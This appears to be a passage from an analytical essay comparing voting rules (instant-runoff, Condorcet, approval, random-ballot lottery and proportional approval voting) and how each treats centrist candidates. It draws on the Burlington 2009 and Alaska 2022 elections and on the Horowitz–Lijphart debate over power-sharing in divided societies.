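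Neither kind of rule measures how much the camps like M. Instant-runoff voting drops M even if both camps value M at 0.9, and a Condorcet rule elects M even if they value M at 0.1. M is the best winner when that value is above 0.44, so choosing between these rules in advance means guessing whether voters will value M above or below 0.44. Approval ballots give at least a little information about how much voters value M.

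Under instant-runoff voting, the camp that expects to lose can still get M elected. If 18 of R's 45 supporters rank M first, M has 28 first choices to R's 27, so R is eliminated and M beats L by 55 to 45. But those 18 voters have to rank M above their own favourite, which an approval ballot never requires.

The usual practical objection to Condorcet rules is that an election may have no Condorcet winner, but this seems to be uncommon. *BallotRank* (2026) reports that 1,056 of 1,070 local council elections in Scotland had a Condorcet winner.

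### When instant-runoff voting protects the middle

Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023) prove in *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* that the centre squeeze has a limit when voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. If at least one candidate stands between 1/6 and 5/6, the instant-runoff winner does too.

Their proof follows the count until only one candidate in that interval is left. If rivals remain on both sides, they stand below 1/6 and above 5/6, so they are more than 2/3 apart. The voters in each gap divide at its midpoint, so the candidate gets half the distance between the nearest rivals. That is more than a third of the votes, too many to be last among three or more candidates. The count therefore eliminates rivals until they remain on only one side. The candidate in the interval is then closer to the middle than any of them and has a majority.

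The interval covers two-thirds of the line, so the guarantee keeps out extremists but does not protect the most central candidate. With candidates at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the one at 0.5 gets 30 percent of first choices, while each rival gets 35 percent, so the central candidate is eliminated first.

Plurality voting doesn't offer even this much. With candidates at 0.15, 0.8 and 0.85, the one at 0.15 wins with 47.5 percent of the vote because the other two split the votes on the right. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the candidate at 0.85 and elects the one at 0.8 by 52.5 percent to 47.5 percent.

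Tomlinson and colleagues also show that, in a symmetrical electorate with up to four candidates, the instant-runoff winner is never more extreme than the plurality winner. With five candidates, the instant-runoff winner can be more extreme. If candidates stand at 0.01, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, plurality voting elects the one at 0.5 with 30 percent. Instant-runoff voting first eliminates the two at the ends. Their votes raise the candidates at 0.2 and 0.8 to 35 percent each, so the centrist is eliminated next.

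Polarisation weakens the guarantee and eventually reverses it. Suppose the electorate is symmetrical but voters become more concentrated towards both ends. A candidate at 0.5 facing rivals at 0 and 1 gets every voter between 1/4 and 3/4. If more than a third of voters are below 1/4 and more than a third are above 3/4, the centrist has less than a third and is eliminated first. Rivals closer to the middle would leave the centrist with even fewer votes.

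The general threshold depends on t, the position with a third of the voters to its left. When t is above 1/4, the protected interval runs from 2t − 1/2 to 3/2 − 2t. If voters are evenly spread, t is 1/3 and the interval starts at 1/6. If t is 0.3, it starts at 0.1, and as t falls to 1/4 the interval grows to cover the whole line and excludes nobody. When t is below 1/4, the guarantee favors the extremes. If one candidate stands at or below 2t and another at or above 1 − 2t, the winner must come from one of those two outer zones.

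The earlier electorate with equal camps around −3 and +3 is far past this point. Against rivals at the two peaks, a candidate at 0 gets 7 percent of first choices. The candidate would get a third of first choices only if the rivals were beyond about −5.1 and +5.1, each more extreme than 98 percent of their own camp. The simulations on survey-based electorates support the same conclusion.

The guarantee also depends on there being only one issue. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2025), in *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting*, prove that it disappears when voters are spread evenly over a rectangle or a box with more dimensions. They construct a chain of elections in which the most central candidate loses the first, the winner of each election loses the next, and a candidate who would lose one on one to everyone else wins the last. So no region smaller than the whole is protected. They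 found that some irregular arrangements of voters have a protected region, but it is usually large. In 33 of 56 school friendship networks, where voters prefer candidates closer to them in the network, it covered 95 percent of the network on average.

### Burlington and Alaska

Two American elections show the squeeze in practice. Burlington, Vermont, elected its mayor by instant-runoff voting in March 2009, and Alaska used the method in an August 2022 special election for its U.S. House seat. The Burlington counts come from *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (2021) and begin after two minor candidates were eliminated. The Alaska counts come from *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022).

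| | Burlington 2009 | Alaska, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First choices | Wright (Republican) 3,297, Kiss (Progressive) 2,982, Montroll (Democrat) 2,554 | Peltola (Democrat) 75,799, Palin (Republican) 58,973, Begich (Republican) 53,810 |
| Eliminated | Montroll | Begich |
| Final count | Kiss 4,314, Wright 4,064 | Peltola 91,266, Palin 86,026 |
| Eliminated candidate against the winner | Montroll 4,067, Kiss 3,477 | Begich 87,859, Peltola 79,451 |
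| Eliminated candidate against the other finalist | Montroll 4,597, Wright 3,668 | Begich 101,217, Palin 63,618 |

In Burlington, plurality voting would have elected Wright, instant-runoff voting elected Kiss, and a Condorcet rule would have elected Montroll. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) points out that Kiss would have lost the instant runoff if 750 of Wright's supporters had moved him to first place. Wright would have fallen to 2,547 votes, seven behind Montroll, and Montroll would have beaten Kiss in the final count.

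In Alaska, voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last similarly helped elect Peltola by voting. If 6,000 of them had stayed home, Palin would have been eliminated instead of Begich, and Begich would have beaten Peltola.

Neither electorate was as divided as the 45/10/45 one, because the middle candidates, Montroll and Begich, each had about 29 percent of first choices. Under the same simple assumptions about utility, the middle candidate was the best winner if the other voters valued that candidate above about 0.20 in Burlington and 0.27 in Alaska, compared with 0.44 in the 45/10/45 electorate. It is therefore more plausible that instant-runoff voting served voters badly in these two elections than that it does so whenever it eliminates a centrist.

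Approval voting might not have elected Begich. Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, assumed that all voters would approve their first choice, none would approve their last, and second choices would be equally likely to be approved whichever candidate they were. Under these assumptions, Begich overtakes Peltola when voters approve an average of about 1.36 candidates each. Because voters in Fargo and St. Louis approved few candidates on average, Clelland concludes that Peltola would probably still have won.

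That threshold looks too high. On the published counts, Begich moves ahead once 35 percent of voters who ranked a second choice also approve that candidate. Because 30 percent of voters ranked only one candidate, this requires an average of only about 1.25 approvals per ballot. The three-candidate races in St. Louis that Clelland cites averaged 1.1 or 1.2, which still favours Peltola, but narrowly.

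The assumption of equal marking matters more. Palin's supporters had good reason to mark Begich as well if they expected Peltola to lead. If about 65 percent of the Palin supporters who ranked Begich second had also marked him, he would have won even if nobody else marked two names.

Graham-Squire and McCune knew of no American ranked-choice election besides these two in which the Condorcet winner lost. They attribute the Alaska result to a close race, a split Republican vote and Palin's unusual divisiveness. The rarity is reassuring, but ballot data leave out any centrists who didn't run because they expected to be squeezed out.

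Burlington voters repealed ranked choice voting after the 2009 election, but Alaskans kept it in 2024 by 743 votes out of more than 321,000 (Alaska Lieutenant Governor's Office, *Lieutenant Governor Nancy Dahlstrom Announces Completion of Ballot Measure 2 Recount*, 2024). In November 2026 Alaskans rejected another repeal by 54 percent to 46 (Huang, *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections*, FairVote, 2026). In the same election Begich, by then the incumbent, kept the House seat with 51 percent in the ranked count, and Peltola won a Senate seat.

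### Drawing one ballot

A lottery is another way to treat two camps fairly. Each voter names one candidate, officials draw a single ballot at random, and the candidate on it wins. A candidate with 40 percent of the votes therefore has a 40 percent chance of winning, even against a rival with 60 percent. Amar (1984), in *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, proposed this method for electing legislators.

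In the 45/10/45 election, the lottery would give L and R each a 45 percent chance of winning and M a 10 percent chance. If the camps value M at 0.2, the average voter can expect 0.45 from the lottery, compared with 0.47 from L and 0.28 from M. If they value M at 0.8, the figures are 0.56, 0.53 and 0.82. The lottery is therefore only slightly worse for voters than electing the best candidate when M is a poor compromise, but much worse when M is a good one.

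The case for the lottery is mainly about fairness. *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* (Saunders 2010) argues that equality between citizens doesn't require majority rule, because a random draw also gives every voter the same chance of deciding the result. In a society split 60 to 40 along fixed lines, majority rule gives the smaller group no chance of deciding it. Saunders thinks both sides may reasonably prefer a chance of getting everything they want to a middle position that satisfies nobody. He recommends the lottery only where a minority would otherwise always lose and no option is terrible, and accepts that majority rule is probably better where majorities shift from issue to issue.

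With a random draw, voters would have no reason to desert their favourite, since a ballot matters only if officials draw it, and then it alone decides the winner. Candidates would always gain from more support. Amar imagines an incumbent with 60 percent approval who could probably win over another 30 percent of voters but has a one-in-ten chance of losing half of the existing supporters. The incumbent shouldn't try under majority rule, where 60 percent is already safe, but clearly should under a random draw.

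Drawing one ballot at random risks electing a dangerous candidate. If Louisiana had drawn one from the first round in 1991, David Duke would have had a nearly one-in-three chance of becoming governor. Amar opposed the method for governors because an eccentric governor "could paralyze the state", while one eccentric among fifty legislators can do little harm.

Amar suggests excluding candidates with under 1 percent of the vote, and Saunders considers a 10 percent minimum, but Duke would have met both thresholds. Saunders also expects fewer protest votes when any ballot might decide the result, and would let courts strike down unjust policies. Courts can do less about a governor's appointments or decisions that officials must make in a day.

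A group with 40 percent of the vote also has an 8 percent chance of losing five draws in a row, which for a four-year office means twenty years out of power. Saunders discusses having groups take fixed turns in office as a remedy, but thinks this impractical because groups change and each would try to get important decisions made during its own turn.

A random draw can be more useful as a fallback that encourages compromise than as a way of choosing the winner. Under the draw, a camp voter in the 45/10/45 election can expect 0.45 plus a tenth of M's value, so electing M for certain is better for voters who value M above one half. If both camps value M that highly, both gain by agreeing on M, and if they value M below one half, neither does. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* describes a voting method based on this bargain, in which people commit to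 approving a compromise on condition that others do the same. In principle it elects M when the camps really like M, which neither instant-runoff voting nor a Condorcet rule can guarantee, but voters have to do far more than mark names.

### Several seats

A council can give each camp some of the seats, and approval ballots work for this too, but not if the seats simply go to the candidates with the most approvals. Suppose there are five seats, 60 percent of voters approve five candidates from group A, and the other 40 percent approve five from group B. If the five most approved candidates win, A takes every seat, even if none of its candidates is moderate. Fargo gave its two commission seats to the two most approved candidates, so one large group could have won both.

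Proportional approval voting uses the same ballots but scores whole councils. Each voter adds 1 to a council's score for the first member they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on, and the council with the highest score wins. If 60 voters approve the A candidates and 40 others approve the B candidates, a council of five A members scores 137. Four A members and one B score 165, and three A members and two B score 170, the highest possible.

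Filling the seats one at a time gives the same council here and makes the reason easier to see. The table shows how much the next candidate from each group would add.

| Seat | Next A candidate | Next B candidate | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | A |
| 2 | 60 ÷ 2 = 30 | 40 | B |
| 3 | 30 | 40 ÷ 2 = 20 | A |
| 4 | 60 ÷ 3 = 20 | 20 | A, by breaking the tie |
| 5 | 60 ÷ 4 = 15 | 20 | B |

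If B won the tie for the fourth seat, A would take the fifth, and the council would still have three members from A and two from B.

Moderates can still win under this method. If everyone in both groups also approved the same five middle candidates, those five would win all the seats. The method elects whatever mixture of candidates people approve, whereas electing the most approved candidates lets the same voters decide every seat.

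Electing a council proportionally may only move the argument about the middle into the council. In the 45/10/45 electorate, if each group approves only its own candidates, a council of nine has four members from each camp and one from the centre. Whenever the camps disagree, the centre member decides. But both camps have their own representatives, who can bargain with each other and leave the centre out, which isn't possible when M holds the only office.

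With two groups, there may be no bargaining. Three A members can outvote two B members on every question, and *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* notes that even a 49 percent faction may have no influence on any decision.

### Appealing across groups or sharing power

Amar found two ideas of representation in the history of American juries. Officials once picked jurors for their moderation and good standing. Later, courts and legislators wanted a cross-section of the community, with all its differences. Political scientists who study countries divided by ethnicity or religion have a similar disagreement about representation.

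Donald Horowitz favours electoral rules that make politicians depend on votes from outside their own group, which gives them a reason to be conciliatory before the election. He has recommended instant-runoff voting in mixed districts, because candidates without a majority of first choices need second choices from voters in other groups.

Instant-runoff voting elects the moderate only for some group sizes. Suppose the larger group has 70 percent of the voters, with 37 percent supporting a hardliner and 33 percent a moderate, while the other 30 percent support the smaller group's candidate. The smaller group's candidate is eliminated first, and if those voters rank the moderate second, the moderate wins 63 to 37. If the hardliner instead has 30 percent, the moderate 25 and the smaller group's candidate 45, the moderate is eliminated first in another case of the centre squeeze, and the hardliner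 wins 55 to 45 if the moderate's supporters rank the hardliner second. Approval voting could still elect the moderate there, since the smaller group's voters could approve both their own candidate and the moderate.

Horowitz's evidence includes Malaysia, where Malay and Chinese parties exchanged votes in mixed districts for decades. Fiji, which was divided between indigenous Fijians and Fijians of Indian descent, provided a more direct test. Its 1997 constitution introduced instant-runoff voting, partly under the influence of Horowitz's ideas.

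In the 1999 election, the moderate Indo-Fijian party that had helped to negotiate the constitution won no seats, and armed rebels overthrew the new government a year later. Jon Fraenkel and Bernard Grofman concluded that the method had failed to encourage moderation. Horowitz replied that they had neglected strategy, and the winning coalition did include parties from both communities. The election is weak evidence about how ordinary voters use second choices, because most voters accepted their party's ranking of the other candidates and so let party leaders decide where their votes went.

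Arend Lijphart wants each group to elect its own representatives in proportion to its size. In his model, consociational democracy, the main groups then govern together, run some of their own affairs, such as schools, and can veto decisions that threaten their vital interests. He objects that under Horowitz's approach a minority can help choose which member of the larger group governs, but may never elect one of its own. The objection applies equally to a moderate who wins on approval ballots, and the African American Aldermanic Caucus in St. Louis had a similar worry about consensus candidates.

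Lijphart's main evidence comes from the Netherlands, Belgium, Austria and Switzerland, which stayed peaceful and democratic despite deep religious, linguistic or ideological divisions. Critics, including Horowitz, argue that those divisions were milder than the ones that lead to civil war. Power-sharing broke down in Cyprus in 1963 and in Lebanon in 1975, though foreign pressure contributed to both failures.

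Both sides draw their evidence from a few countries that differ in wealth, neighbours and history as well as in voting rules. The cases still suggest that sharing power needs leaders who want it to work. A middle candidate also needs the camps to cooperate, but has fewer people to persuade.

### Offices that one person holds

A city has one mayor, and most countries with a president have only one president. Lijphart prefers parliamentary government partly because a cabinet, unlike a single president, can include several groups. Switzerland has a seven-member executive in which the main parties sit together, and Bosnia and Herzegovina has a three-member presidency with a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb. A city could similarly move powers from its mayor to a proportionally elected council. Each arrangement makes deadlock more likely, and none helps a city that has already decided to elect a powerful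 mayor.

Horowitz instead proposes keeping the single office but requiring the winner to have support from several groups. In Nigeria's 1979 presidential election, the winner needed the most votes nationally and at least a quarter of the vote in two-thirds of the 19 states. Shehu Shagari reached a quarter in 12 states, and the courts had to decide whether 12 was two-thirds of 19. They ruled that he had won.

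A rule that requires the winner to have support in every camp can leave nobody elected when each voter has only one vote. If a winner in the 45/10/45 electorate needed a quarter of the votes in each camp, and everyone voted for their own side, all three candidates would fail. With approval ballots, M could pass if a quarter of each camp also approved M, although L and R would still have more approvals overall. The city would then have to decide whether enough support in every camp should be sufficient to win.
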